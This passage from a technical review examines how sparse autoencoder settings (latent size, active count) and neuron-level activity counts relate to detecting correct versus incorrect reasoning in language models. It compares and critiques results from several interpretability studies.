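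Although this information is real, an entry that tracks position would make a sum over entries depend partly on how a solution is laid out. Sun and colleagues also found that dense entries tend to come in pairs with opposite directions. If one entry in a pair stood for confidence and the other for doubt, a plain sum would treat them alike, whereas a probe could give them opposite weights.

### Splitting and absorption in larger dictionaries

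Increasing d often replaces one general entry with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found an example in a Gemma SAE with about 16,000 entries. Two entries respond to tokens that start with L, one to lowercase and the other to uppercase. A probe that can use both entries detects these tokens much better than a probe limited to one.

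Absorption is harder to notice. Another SAE of the same size has an entry that responds to most words starting with S but stays at zero for "short", where a second entry specific to that word activates instead. The second entry's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first entry's does, but the second entry activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the second entry, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" part from the entry's direction, switching the entry off no longer had a significant effect.

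The pressure for sparsity explains this. Every time "short" occurs, "starts with S" is also true, so a code that represents them separately needs two active entries. If the entry for "short" includes the "starts with S" direction, that entry alone reconstructs the input equally well. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared between those two but did not affect the others.

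Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested on language models. It was more common at larger d and at smaller K. Splitting was also more common at small K. If absorption or splitting scatters a signal of correctness, the scattering should grow as d increases and shrink as K increases, whereas Liu and colleagues expect it to grow with both.

### No single set of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found no sign that increasing d eventually splits an SAE's features into a basic set that would settle what the entries should be. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 entries each, on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and moved entries from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

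Some of the moved entries lowered the smaller SAE's reconstruction error, so they carried information it had missed. Others raised the error because they duplicated what it already represented, but these could replace similar entries instead of being added. A larger d therefore adds both new features and new versions of old ones. If a sign of faulty reasoning is rare, a small dictionary may have no entry for it, in which case a larger d would improve separability.

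Some entries in the larger SAEs each resembled several entries in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small code might have three entries for colours and three for shapes, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger code can have nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, and describe the same square with one. To test whether entries in real SAEs are also combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. An entry for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

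With a larger d, new features raise the number of entries needed to represent an input, while combinations lower it. With K fixed, the Top-K rule keeps the same number of entries either way, so if combinations have the stronger effect, more of those entries contribute little. The experiments on GPT-2 don't show which effect would be stronger in a code for mathematical sentences.

### Many entries for one curved feature

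Some features vary in more than whether they are present. In GPT-2, for example, the activations for the days of the week form a circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that each entry responded to one arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. The training loss kept falling slightly as they added entries, and levelled off only after dozens.

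They worked out what this could mean for a large dictionary. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature that has n entries is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that extra entries keep paying off slowly. An SAE with d entries lowers its loss most by placing each new entry where it helps most, which leads to two cases:

- If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one entry grows in proportion to d.
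- If β is smaller than α, it grows only in proportion to d^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, doubling d would add only 66% more features. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a case in which the most common feature is curved and all others are simply present or absent. With a small β, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because about 97 million entries tiled the curved one.

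Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, since nobody knows α or β for a language model. Some of their results suggest they do not. When the points varied in both angle and distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and the loss levelled off early. They used an L1 penalty in these tests, so a Top-K code might behave differently.

### What scattering would do to a score

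Nobody has checked whether a sign of faulty reasoning splits, combines or tiles in these ways. An invented case shows how much each would matter if it did. A sentence mentions fractions and may or may not contain an error, and both features have strength 1:

| How the code represents the error | Sum without error | Sum with error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for all errors | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Split into one entry per kind of error | 1 | 2 | 1 |
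| Tiled, with many entries along a curve | 1 | about 2 | about 1 |
| Combined into one entry for "error in a fraction" | 1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

Splitting and tiling leave the gap almost unchanged, because each error still activates an entry at about full strength. They would affect a probe more, because it would have fewer labelled errors per entry to train on.

Combining reduces the gap because one entry replaces two and its value is less than their sum. Absorption lowers the total for the same reason. Only this effect, among those seen in these experiments, could explain lower accuracy at d = 28,672 with a plain sum. It does not explain a fall in accuracy at K = 1,024, because a larger K reduces the need to use one entry in place of two.

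## Sweeps of active count in other systems

Researchers have varied the number of active entries in several systems, including UniCog, and measured a labelled outcome, such as whether an answer was correct. If intermediate codes separate correct from incorrect reasoning best for a general reason, the other systems should show similar peaks. The comparison is loose because the other researchers all scored codes with trained classifiers, matches with word patterns or the model's own answers, rather than with a plain sum.

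The studies also varied different things. Some trained a new autoencoder for each K, which changes what the entries represent. Others trained a single model and masked entries afterwards, or limited how many neurons a classifier could use.

### A peak in predicting a vision model's errors

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) reports the result closest to UniCog's. It predicts when CLIP, a model that matches images with text, will misclassify an image. Its SAE gives each part of an image a code with 49,152 entries. The method averages these codes over the image, keeps the K largest entries of the average and passes them to a five-layer neural network, which assigns one of four labels: correct, or an error on an ordinary image, a corrupted image or an image altered by an attacker.

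Ma and colleagues repeated the training for values of K from 50 to 49,152. The SAE first learns to reconstruct CLIP's activations under an L1 penalty. The network then learns the labels while the SAE stays fixed, and finally the two train together. In this last stage, only the entries the mask keeps receive a training signal from the labels, so K affects what the SAE learns as well as which entries the network receives.

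Accuracy on three collections of photographs rose up to K = 300 and was slightly lower beyond it:

| Input to the network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 largest entries | 88.1% | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| 500 largest entries | 87.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| All 49,152 entries | 87.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
| CLIP's activations, without an SAE | 80.7% | 68.7% | 63.5% |

Keeping every entry lowers accuracy by 0.4, 2.3 and 0.9 points compared with K = 300. The standard deviations over three training runs at K = 300 were 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 points, so the drop on CIFAR-10 is within the noise and the other two probably are not. The CIFAR-100 drop may be overstated, because the three runs averaged 76.3%, half a point below the figure in the sweep. Ma and colleagues also appear to have chosen K = 300 by its accuracy on the test images, which biases the comparison slightly towards that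 value.

Most of the drop in accuracy occurs between K = 300 and K = 500. After that, a hundredfold increase in K changes accuracy by at most 0.4 points. If each additional entry added noise, accuracy should keep falling. One likely reason it doesn't is that K = 49,152 only removes the limit on how many entries can be active. The ReLU and the L1 penalty still leave many entries at zero, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many are active in an average image.

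The FailSAE paper concludes that a small subset of entries holds most of the useful information and that the rest may be redundant or distracting. Liu and colleagues propose that the signal scatters, whereas in FailSAE it stays concentrated and the extra entries make the signal harder for a trained network to use.

Ma and colleagues sorted the 1,000 most often active entries into those specific to one kind of object and those that respond to many kinds or to style. For correctly classified images, 703 were specific and 297 were not. For errors on ordinary images, 586 were specific and 414 were not. This signal might not have shown up in a plain sum, because the rise in one group would offset the fall in the other.

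The choice of K also matters much less than the rest of the method. Using CLIP's activations directly lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points. When Ma and colleagues left out the joint training, FailSAE lost 2.2, 5.3 and 6.5 points on the three collections, so joint training accounts for some of that gap.

### When fewer neurons do better

A peak can also appear without a sparse code. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) predicts whether a language model's answer to a factual question will be false. It uses the activations of the model's feed-forward neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer.

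They ranked neurons by how much their average contributions differed between true and false answers on the CounterFact dataset. They then used the top-ranked neurons to train logistic classifiers on two other question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they varied the number of neurons each classifier received from one to about 5,000, or 1% of the total, without changing the neurons themselves.

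On TriviaQA, AUC rose quickly over the first few hundred neurons and then levelled off. It peaked at 512 neurons for Mistral and 256 for Qwen and Llama. Sixteen neurons were enough to beat a linear classifier on all the activations of the final layer. The curves for TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions, were less smooth and peaked at larger neuron counts.

These peaks depend on the classifier. With about 4,000 neurons, the logistic classifier had an AUC of 0.80 for Mistral, 0.74 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama on TriviaQA. A small neural network using the same neurons reached 0.84, 0.83 and 0.83, so the larger sets still contained plenty of information that the logistic classifier could not use. Derogar Odolou and colleagues also gave the network an advantage by rescaling its inputs but not the logistic classifier's.

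The advantage of selected neurons over random ones shrank as the sets grew. Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared the neurons they selected with 250 random sets from the same layers, at sizes from 4 to 256 neurons. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons were better on average at every size, and their lead was largest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they were better up to 64 neurons for Mistral and 128 for Llama, but not at any size for Qwen.

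With about 4,000 neurons from all layers, random sets did slightly better than selected sets even on CounterFact, the dataset used to rank the neurons. The random sets' average AUC was 0.829 for Mistral, 0.753 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 for the selected sets. Ranking neurons one at a time can fill a set with redundant neurons. *NeuroActiSep* does not directly measure this redundancy, but *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports an example in another model, Gemma 3 4B, where 19 of 22 neurons selected for predicting false answers had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with other neurons.

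The clearest case of a smaller set of neurons outperforming a larger one is in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of false answers from medical language models. For BioMistral, a classifier on a full layer had an AUC of 0.769, while classifiers on 500 random neurons from that layer averaged 0.807. A random part of a layer cannot contain more information than the whole layer, so the difference must come from the estimation noise that Fan and Fan analysed, which accumulates as a classifier learns more weights.

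The same noise could explain some of the fall in FailSAE, where a network has to learn how to use the additional entries. UniCog's sum has no weights to learn, so these peaks are weak evidence that UniCog's accuracy should fall at large K. They do suggest that information about errors can be spread over many units and still be easy to recover from a few hundred.

### An activation budget for each reasoning step

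Yang and colleagues worked with mathematical reasoning. Unlike UniCog's, their encoder receives the problem and all earlier steps along with the current one. The decoder reconstructs the current step from the sparse code, the problem and the earlier steps. If a step reuses a number from an earlier line, the code only needs to indicate which number, because the decoder can copy it. The code should therefore contain mainly what is new in the step. It could also represent errors that depend on the problem, which UniCog's encoder does not receive.

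To check that old information stays out of the code, Yang and colleagues decoded the code for one step in the context of a different problem. Language model judges compared the result with the original context and rated its independence at 4.9 or more out of 5. Their instructions were to give even incoherent text a high score if it did not repeat the original context. The test is therefore good evidence that little context leaks into the code, but weaker evidence that the code holds a usable description of the step.

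The code has as many entries as the encoder's activation vector, 896 for the Qwen version. Yang and colleagues set a budget for the sum of the entries, not the number of active ones, and adjust the L1 penalty during training until the average code meets it. They trained separate Qwen versions with budgets of 3, 5 and 10.

Their comparison of these budgets did not measure correctness. They used a tool called Neuron to Graph, which looks for word patterns that predict when an entry is active, and reported its F1 score, a combined measure of missed activations and false alarms:

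| Budget | GSM8K | NuminaMath | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 61.0 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 76.2 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores at a budget of 3 to crowding, where several reasoning concepts are forced into one entry. A budget of 10, the largest they tried, was best on all three datasets, but on NuminaMath a budget of 5 did worse than 3. Because they tried nothing above 10, the sweep cannot show whether a code can be too large.

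The rise may have another explanation. In the Qwen version, an average GSM8K step has about 260 of 896 entries active (29%), close to the 250 that the earlier capacity estimate allowed for a budget of 10. The average Jaccard similarity between two steps is 0.67, meaning that 67% of the entries active in either step are active in both. If each step has 260 active entries, the two share about 209, so a typical active entry is active in roughly 80% of steps.

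Such entries are easy to predict. If an entry is active 80% of the time, always predicting that it is active gives an F1 score of 89, higher than the average score in any of these tests. Gao and colleagues saw the same problem when they used this tool on SAEs whose entries were active very often. If a larger budget produces more such entries, F1 would rise even if the entries became no clearer. Yang and colleagues do not report how often entries are active at budgets of 3 and 5, so the size of this effect is unknown.

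They tested correctness only at a budget of 10. A three-layer neural network read the code of a step and predicted whether the step was correct. Most steps were, so always guessing "correct" already scores about 70%:

| Input to the classifier | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the more common label) | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, sparse code | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| Qwen, dense vector before the code | 72.3% | 74.5% |
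| Llama, sparse code | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Llama, dense vector before the code | 73.4% | 79.1% |
| Ordinary token-level SAE, last token | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary token-level SAE, all tokens combined | 74.4% | 86.9% |

The sparse codes did 6 to 8 points better than the dense vectors. They cannot contain more information, because the encoder computes them from the dense vectors. The encoder is a single neural-network layer, so a three-layer classifier with enough units could learn the same step.

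The results for step length suggest that the dense classifiers were poorly trained. The Qwen classifier on the sparse code predicted the length of a GSM8K step with an error of 2.1 tokens. With the dense vector, the error was 22.7 tokens, not far below the 28.0 from always guessing the average length. The dense vector must contain the length, since the sparse code is computed from it, so better training might also close much of the gap in predicting correctness.

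On MATH-500, an ordinary SAE that encodes each token did slightly better than either step-level version, but the ranking was reversed on GSM8K. For the combined result in the last row, Yang and colleagues trained a transformer to aggregate the codes of all the tokens in a step, though the last token alone did almost as well. A program labeled GSM8K by checking the numerical results, and GPT-4o-mini judged the steps on MATH-500.

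Yang and colleagues weighted votes among 16 samples by the predicted probability of correctness, which gave small gains over self-consistency. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy rose from 46.2% to 46.8% on GSM8K and, on two sets of simpler word problems, from 29.7% to 33.0% (SVAMP) and from 59.4% to 61.7% (MultiArith). Llama-3.2-1B gained 2.8, 2.3 and 1.1 points on the same three benchmarks. The scores are consistent with test sets of 500, 300 and 180 problems, and if those were the sizes, no gain was more than 14 problems.

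The method helped larger models even less. Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.6 points on MATH-500 and nothing on the two AIME sets. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved one more AIME 2024 problem and did not change on AIME 2025 or MATH-500. As with UniCog, a vote that changes scores so little would be a poor way to compare budgets, and Yang and colleagues did not use it for that.

### Sparse entries that take part in the reasoning

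Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dense States*, made a sparse code part of a language model's computation. Their model, based on Llama-3.2-1B, works through a problem in a series of vectors instead of writing out the steps. It uses a sparse transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the next vector instead of rebuilding the current one. The transcoder adds the contributions of its K largest entries to a linear prediction. The transcoder's latent size is 16 times the model's width.

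Wang and colleagues trained the model with K = 128 active entries and changed K only when it was answering questions. They measured the accuracy of the final answers directly, so they needed no classifier. Accuracy rose with K, while the number of reasoning steps stayed about the same. The paper shows the accuracies for each K only in a chart. In a separate test, switching off the sparse part lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 40.2% to 35.2%, so all 128 entries together add about five points.

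This rise differs from a rise in separability. The entries help produce the answer, so removing some damages the reasoning itself. In a code that only describes a finished solution, fewer entries could instead make errors easier to detect.

The entries also don't contribute independently. Removing the strongest entry at every step lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and removing the ten strongest lowered it by 16.5, while removing ten random active entries lowered it by only 0.7. Removing the ten strongest lowered accuracy more than three times as much as switching off the whole sparse part. If Wang and colleagues used the same trained model for both tests, the remaining 118 entries must have lowered accuracy on their own, perhaps because the strongest ones normally balance them. Lowering K has a smaller effect because it removes the weakest entries first.

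Changing K after training has a more general problem, which Gao and colleagues found in ordinary SAEs. When they trained an SAE with one K and then used other values, reconstruction improved until K was slightly above the training value, then became substantially worse. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to K, and they mostly removed it by adding a second term to the training loss with four times as many active entries. Without such a correction, a sweep that changes K after training can peak near the training value regardless of what the code represents. Liu and colleagues avoided this in UniCog if they trained a new encoder for every K, as their comparison seems to require.

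### Reading known concepts from the code

The widest sweeps over K and d used simpler concepts than correctness. Gao and colleagues trained a new SAE for each setting and tested it on 61 classification tasks. For each task, they fitted a logistic classifier to every entry separately and kept the best one. The score first rose and then fell as K grew.

The classifiers used each entry's value before the Top-K rule set any to zero. A feature too weak to be among the K largest entries could therefore still affect the classification, so the low scores at small K must come from the directions the SAE had learned. This fits the experiments by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, in which too small a K mixed several features into one entry.

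The scores were worse at K = 512, where many entries were active very often. GPT-2 small has only 768 activations per token, and Gao and colleagues point out that reconstruction becomes trivial as K approaches that number. The training loss then does little to push the SAE toward meaningful directions. UniCog's default K is 57% of the 896 numbers in its encoder's output, and its largest K is greater than 896. The same limit may not apply to UniCog, because it has to regenerate text, which is harder than reconstructing those numbers. If it does apply, it could cause a fall at large K that is unrelated to scattering.

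Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of test on a larger scale in *SAEBench*. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models. The SAEs had about 4,000 to 65,000 entries and average active counts from 20 to 1,000. For each concept, such as a person's profession, they picked the entry whose average differed most between texts with and without the concept, and trained a classifier on that entry alone.

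Moderate active counts sometimes scored best, but the differences between SAEs were small. The best single-entry results came from SAEs with 65,000 entries, an L1 penalty and more than 200 active entries, a count above the range most researchers use. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an active count between 50 and 150 as a compromise between several tests, not as the best value for any one of them.

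Scores on two of those tests were better with active counts above 400. One test checks whether changing a few entries can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without affecting another, such as its language. The other switches off the entries for one class and checks whether classifiers for other classes still work. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a small active count forces several concepts into the same entries, the same crowding explanation as before. Their results show no sign that hundreds of active entries scatter the concepts too widely for these tests.

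Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that classifiers gave better results with SAEs that had higher active counts, with no later decline. They used published SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and trained logistic classifiers for 113 yes-or-no tasks, including whether an answer to a science question is right. Classifiers that read more entries also did better. These comparisons used only the last token of each text.

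They also compared the codes with the model's own activations, using several kinds of classifier. A classifier on the code beat these baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. Taking each entry's maximum over all tokens raised the figure to 19.6% in a test on 60 datasets, but it fell to 8.7% when the baselines could combine tokens too. The large advantage of sparse over dense vectors in the step-level experiments therefore looks more like a result of weak baselines than a general benefit of sparse codes.

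A signal can scatter across several entries when K is very small. *From Tokens to Policy* (2026) uses sparse codes of images to find the attributes that change how well a treatment works. With a code trained at K = 5, the signal for an attribute spread over several correlated entries, and K = 20 worked better. This is the opposite of the explanation from Liu and colleagues, who expect scattering at large K.

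Dead entries can also cause a fall at small K. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with average active counts from 15 to 45 and repeated each setting five times. The Matryoshka SAE, a design that learns broad features before detailed ones, did worse at low active counts, apparently because many of its entries had died during training. A drop in UniCog's accuracy at K = 128 could have the same cause, and ruling this out would require a count of dead entries at each setting.

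Latent size had no consistent effect. Kantamneni and colleagues found that it hardly mattered between 16,000 and 1 million entries. In similar tests on GPT-2 by Leask and colleagues, the effect varied by dataset. Gao and colleagues generally found that larger codes were better.

One of Karvonen and colleagues' tests does show larger codes doing worse. The researchers took a classifier that had learned to rely on gender to predict profession, switched off the 20 entries most closely tied to gender, and checked whether the classifier improved. For most SAE designs, it improved less at larger d, and this held when they switched off more or fewer entries. They suspect splitting or absorption is the cause. Only absorption would weaken a plain sum. They also trained every SAE on the same amount of data, which may have left the largest ones less well trained.

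### The sweeps compared

The table covers only active counts, activation budgets and numbers of neurons. Individual results for three of the sweeps appear only in charts, so the size of the effect is unclear.

| System | Range | Readout | Shape | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FailSAE (Ma and colleagues) | 50 to 49,152 entries kept, with retraining | Five-layer network | Peak at 300 | 0.4 to 2.3 points lower with all entries |
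| NeuroActiSep on TriviaQA (Derogar Odolou and colleagues) | 1 neuron to 1% of all neurons | Logistic classifier | Rise, then nearly flat; best at 256 or 512 | Chart only |
| BioMistral (*Readable but Not Controllable*) | 500 random neurons or a full layer | Trained classifier | Better with 500 | AUC 0.04 higher |
| Step-level SAE (Yang and colleagues) | Budgets of 3, 5 and 10, set in training | Match with word patterns | Rise on two datasets, dip and rise on the third | 9 to 39 points of F1 from 3 to 10 |
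| Sparse transcoder (Wang and colleagues) | K changed after training at 128 | The model's own answers | Rise | About 5 points between no sparse entries and 128 |
| SAEs on GPT-2 small (Gao and colleagues) | K up to 512, set in training | Logistic classifier on the best entry | Peak below 512 | Chart only |
| SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) | Average of 20 to 1,000 active entries, set in training | Classifier on one entry | Sometimes a peak; best overall above 200 | Small |
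| SAEs on Gemma-2-9B (Kantamneni and colleagues) | Published SAEs with different active counts | Logistic classifier on several entries | Rise | Chart only |

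## Counts of active units in correct and incorrect reasoning

In the sweeps, researchers chose how many entries or neurons to use and measured the outcome. Others left a language model unchanged and recorded how its activity differed between correct and incorrect solutions. If faulty reasoning brings in redundant signals, as Liu and colleagues suggest, a model should use more of its units when it reasons incorrectly.

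### Counting the neurons a solution uses

*Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?* introduces neuron-agreement decoding, which picks one solution out of many by looking only at which feed-forward neurons the model used to write each one. For each generated token, the method computes a neuron's contribution score by multiplying its activation by how much its output favours that token. It takes the 64 highest-scoring neurons in each layer and counts the top 500 of those as active for that token. It then merges the active neurons of all the tokens in each 32-token chunk, and merges the chunks into one set for the whole solution. The chunks don't affect the final set, because active neurons are selected separately for each token. They are only used to track the set's growth and to allow stopping early.

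The method therefore fixes the active count per token at 500, out of about 350,000 neurons in Qwen3-4B, much as UniCog fixes 512 entries per sentence. How often the same neurons are active across different tokens still varies.

To compare two solutions, the method uses the Jaccard similarity of their neuron sets. In this invented case, each solution has two tokens and each token has three active neurons:

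| Solution | First token | Second token | Different neurons | Total similarity to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 0.97 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 0.94 |
| C | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 6, 7 | 3 | 0.31 |

A and B share four of their five neurons, so their similarity is 0.8. C shares only neuron 1 with each of them, for similarities of 0.17 and 0.14. Choosing the solution with the fewest neurons gives C, while choosing the one with the greatest agreement gives A. The two criteria are related, because Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the ratio of the smaller set's size to the larger's. A solution with 20,000 neurons can have a similarity of at most 0.5 with one that has 10,000.

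The researchers sampled 64 solutions to each AIME 2024 problem from the thinking version of Qwen3-4B. Correct solutions activated far fewer distinct neurons than incorrect ones, even at the same number of tokens. Correct solutions to the same problem also tended to activate similar neurons, while incorrect ones lay at the edges of the clusters of similar solutions. The researchers explain this by suggesting that failed attempts keep switching strategies. The number of active neurons also rose with the entropy of the model's token probabilities, so it may partly measure the model's uncertainty, which those probabilities already show.

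Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Active Few-Shot Learning for LLMs*, used a similar count on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, and also found that wrong predictions activated more distinct neurons than correct ones. The t-statistic of 3.57 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the difference could still be small. If the test covered all 12,034 questions, d-prime would be only about 0.07 and the AUC about 0.52. The comparison also mixes easy and hard questions, whereas neuron-agreement decoding compares solutions to the same problem.

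### Choosing one solution out of 64

The next table compares the decoding rules with a majority vote on the two AIME sets (60 problems in total) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agreement column is for the rule that adds up each solution's similarities to its nearest neighbours.

| Model | Test | Average single answer | Majority vote | Agreement | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
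| Qwen3-4B, thinking | AIME | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | GPQA | 66.3% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | AIME | 70.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | GPQA | 58.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | AIME | 51.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | GPQA | 59.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons beat the average single answer in all six comparisons, so the count carries some information about correctness, but it lost to a majority vote in all six. Agreement tied with the vote three times, won once by one GPQA question, and lost twice, by one AIME problem for one model and seven for another. The paper's abstract says the method matches majority voting, which is fair for agreement in most comparisons but not for the count.

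Majority voting doesn't work for computer programs, since two correct programs rarely have the same text. Choosing the answer with the fewest active neurons did worse than the average single answer in seven of nine cases, across three models and three coding benchmarks. For the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, it lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 92.7% on HumanEval and from 61.9% to 58.1% on LiveCodeBench. Choosing the fewest neurons did much better than choosing the most in mathematics and science, but on code the difference shrank and sometimes reversed, so broad activity is not a general sign of error. The researchers suggest that this is because programming draws on a wider range of knowledge and allows many valid solutions.

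A stricter test applies the rule after the first 32 tokens of each of the 64 attempts and continues only the chosen one. Choosing the attempt with the fewest active neurons still gave 80.0%, 76.7% and 61.7% on AIME for the three models, 5 to 10 points above the average single answer. On GPQA the gains were 1.4, 0 and 3.9 points. Because the openings are equally long, the count can't simply reflect how much text the model has written, although an opening may hint at how long the solution will become.

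### Keeping more neurons and reading more text

Two further tests in the paper are relevant to whether a code can be too large. In the first, the researchers kept only the neurons with the highest contribution scores over the whole solution, limiting their number to between 2,000 and 200,000, and then removed the limit. The counts for correct and incorrect solutions moved further apart as the limit rose, and were most separable without one.

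That counts against the idea that weak entries only dilute the signal. The researchers suggest that a small cap keeps the main lines of reasoning and loses finer detail. But the threshold of 500 neurons per token applied throughout, so each token's code was always sparse. An average AIME solution from this model has about 14,400 tokens, so it contains about 7.2 million selections, each of one neuron at one token. If the cap applied to these selections, even the cap of 200,000 discarded 97% of them. The test therefore varied how much of a solution's record to keep, not K for each token. A fixed cap also gives short and long solutions the same number of selections, so part of the improvement from removing it may come from differences in length.

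In the second test, the researchers applied the agreement rule at different points in the solution, from token 32 to token 16,384. For the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, stopping at token 4,096 gave 86.7% on AIME, compared with 85.0% for the full solution. They attribute the lower score for the full solution to accumulating noise and a diluted signal. The difference is one problem out of 60, and 4,096 was the best of several stopping points, so the result is weak evidence of a decline.

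There is still a good reason to expect one. A merged set records whether a neuron was ever active, which is the same as taking a maximum over tokens, and Boureau and colleagues showed that taking a maximum works best over an intermediate number of places. Over 14,400 tokens, even a neuron active for only 0.05% of tokens in correct solutions and 0.1% in incorrect ones appears in nearly all merged sets of both kinds.

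An average over tokens doesn't fill up in this way. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) averages a different measure of activity over the first quarter, half or three quarters of each solution. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-1.7B, the AUC was 0.69, 0.75 and 0.77 for these portions, and 0.78 for the full solution. Two larger Qwen3 models also improved at first and then levelled off. If neuron-agreement decoding does lose accuracy late in a solution, it is probably because sets are merged over time. This merging differs from the scattering that Liu and colleagues propose, which occurs among the entries of one code.

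### Movement between tokens

Furuya and Tanimura measured how far a model's internal state moves as it generates text. For each token t and layer l, they computed the distance from the previous token's activation vector, h(t − 1, l), to the current one, h(t, l). They then averaged these distances over layers, giving more weight to the layers that changed the token's vector most, and averaged the results over tokens.

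Correct solutions had larger movements in models trained to write long chains of reasoning. For three Qwen3 models, movement predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.78 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.84 on GSM8K. The AUC was lower on questions that depend on knowledge, and it was only 0.54 and 0.56 on MATH-500 for two models not trained to write long chains of reasoning. In the Qwen3 models, shorter solutions were more often correct, and the number of generated tokens predicted correctness about as well as movement did. In Qwen3-4B, movement still predicted correctness among MATH-500 solutions of similar length.

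On GSM8K, neighbouring states pointed in more similar directions in incorrect solutions, and this separated correct from incorrect solutions as well as the full movement score did. The cosine similarity between neighbouring states had AUCs of 0.19, 0.17 and 0.16 for the three Qwen3 models, which become 0.81, 0.83 and 0.84 when the score's sign is reversed. Furuya and Tanimura conclude from AUCs well below 0.5 that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movements and less in their direction, but AUCs this low are informative because the sign can be reversed.

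Correct solutions can make larger movements and still use fewer neurons, so the two findings are compatible. Suppose three neurons are active per token, each with value 1. One solution alternates between neurons 1, 2, 3 and neurons 4, 5, 6. Each step changes six values, a distance of 2.45, but the solution uses only six neurons in total. Another solution replaces one neuron at each step, going from 1, 2, 3 to 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each step covers a distance of only 1.41, but after ten tokens the solution has used 12 neurons. A correct solution could resemble the first, with large moves among a limited set of neurons, but nobody has measured both quantities on the same solutions.

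The movement score can also fall while accuracy rises. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions to the test problems, its accuracy on those problems rose slightly and the movement score fell steadily. Including part of a worked solution in the prompt also raised accuracy, but lowered the score for both correct and incorrect answers. Furuya and Tanimura interpret the score as a sign of how much reasoning the model does for itself. If so, the score predicts success only when the problem requires such reasoning.

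### Where solutions end up

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) used only the activations at the start and end of the reasoning block, subtracting the first from the second at every layer. They averaged these changes separately over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to get one reference point for each group. A new solution gets the label of the nearer reference point, without any further training.

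The method correctly labelled 80.9% of the AIME 2024 solutions by Nemotron, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Since 45% of those solutions were correct, always guessing "incorrect" would have scored 55%. For Polaris-4B, a stronger model, the method's labels were right 81.1% of the time, but always guessing "correct" would have scored 79.2%. The method recognised 51% of Polaris-4B's incorrect solutions, compared with 87% of Nemotron's. On a mixture of subjects outside mathematics, it correctly labelled 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions, while always guessing the more common label would have scored 68%.

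Liang and colleagues also ranked 64 solutions per problem by distance to the reference point for correct solutions and took a majority vote among the closest 16. Across three models and three tests, this vote was always at least as accurate as a vote among all 64. The largest gain was on AIME 2024 with Nemotron, where accuracy rose from 56.7% to 70.0%, or by four problems out of 30. Most other gains on AIME were one problem.

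The separation was weaker in models trained only to imitate worked solutions than in models trained by reinforcement learning. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because imitation training includes no examples of failure. That explanation is untested, since the models also differed in other ways, but the result implies that separability depends on the model as well as on how researchers encode its activity. The method doesn't show whether correct solutions involve more or less activity, because a reference point can be higher in some dimensions and lower in others.

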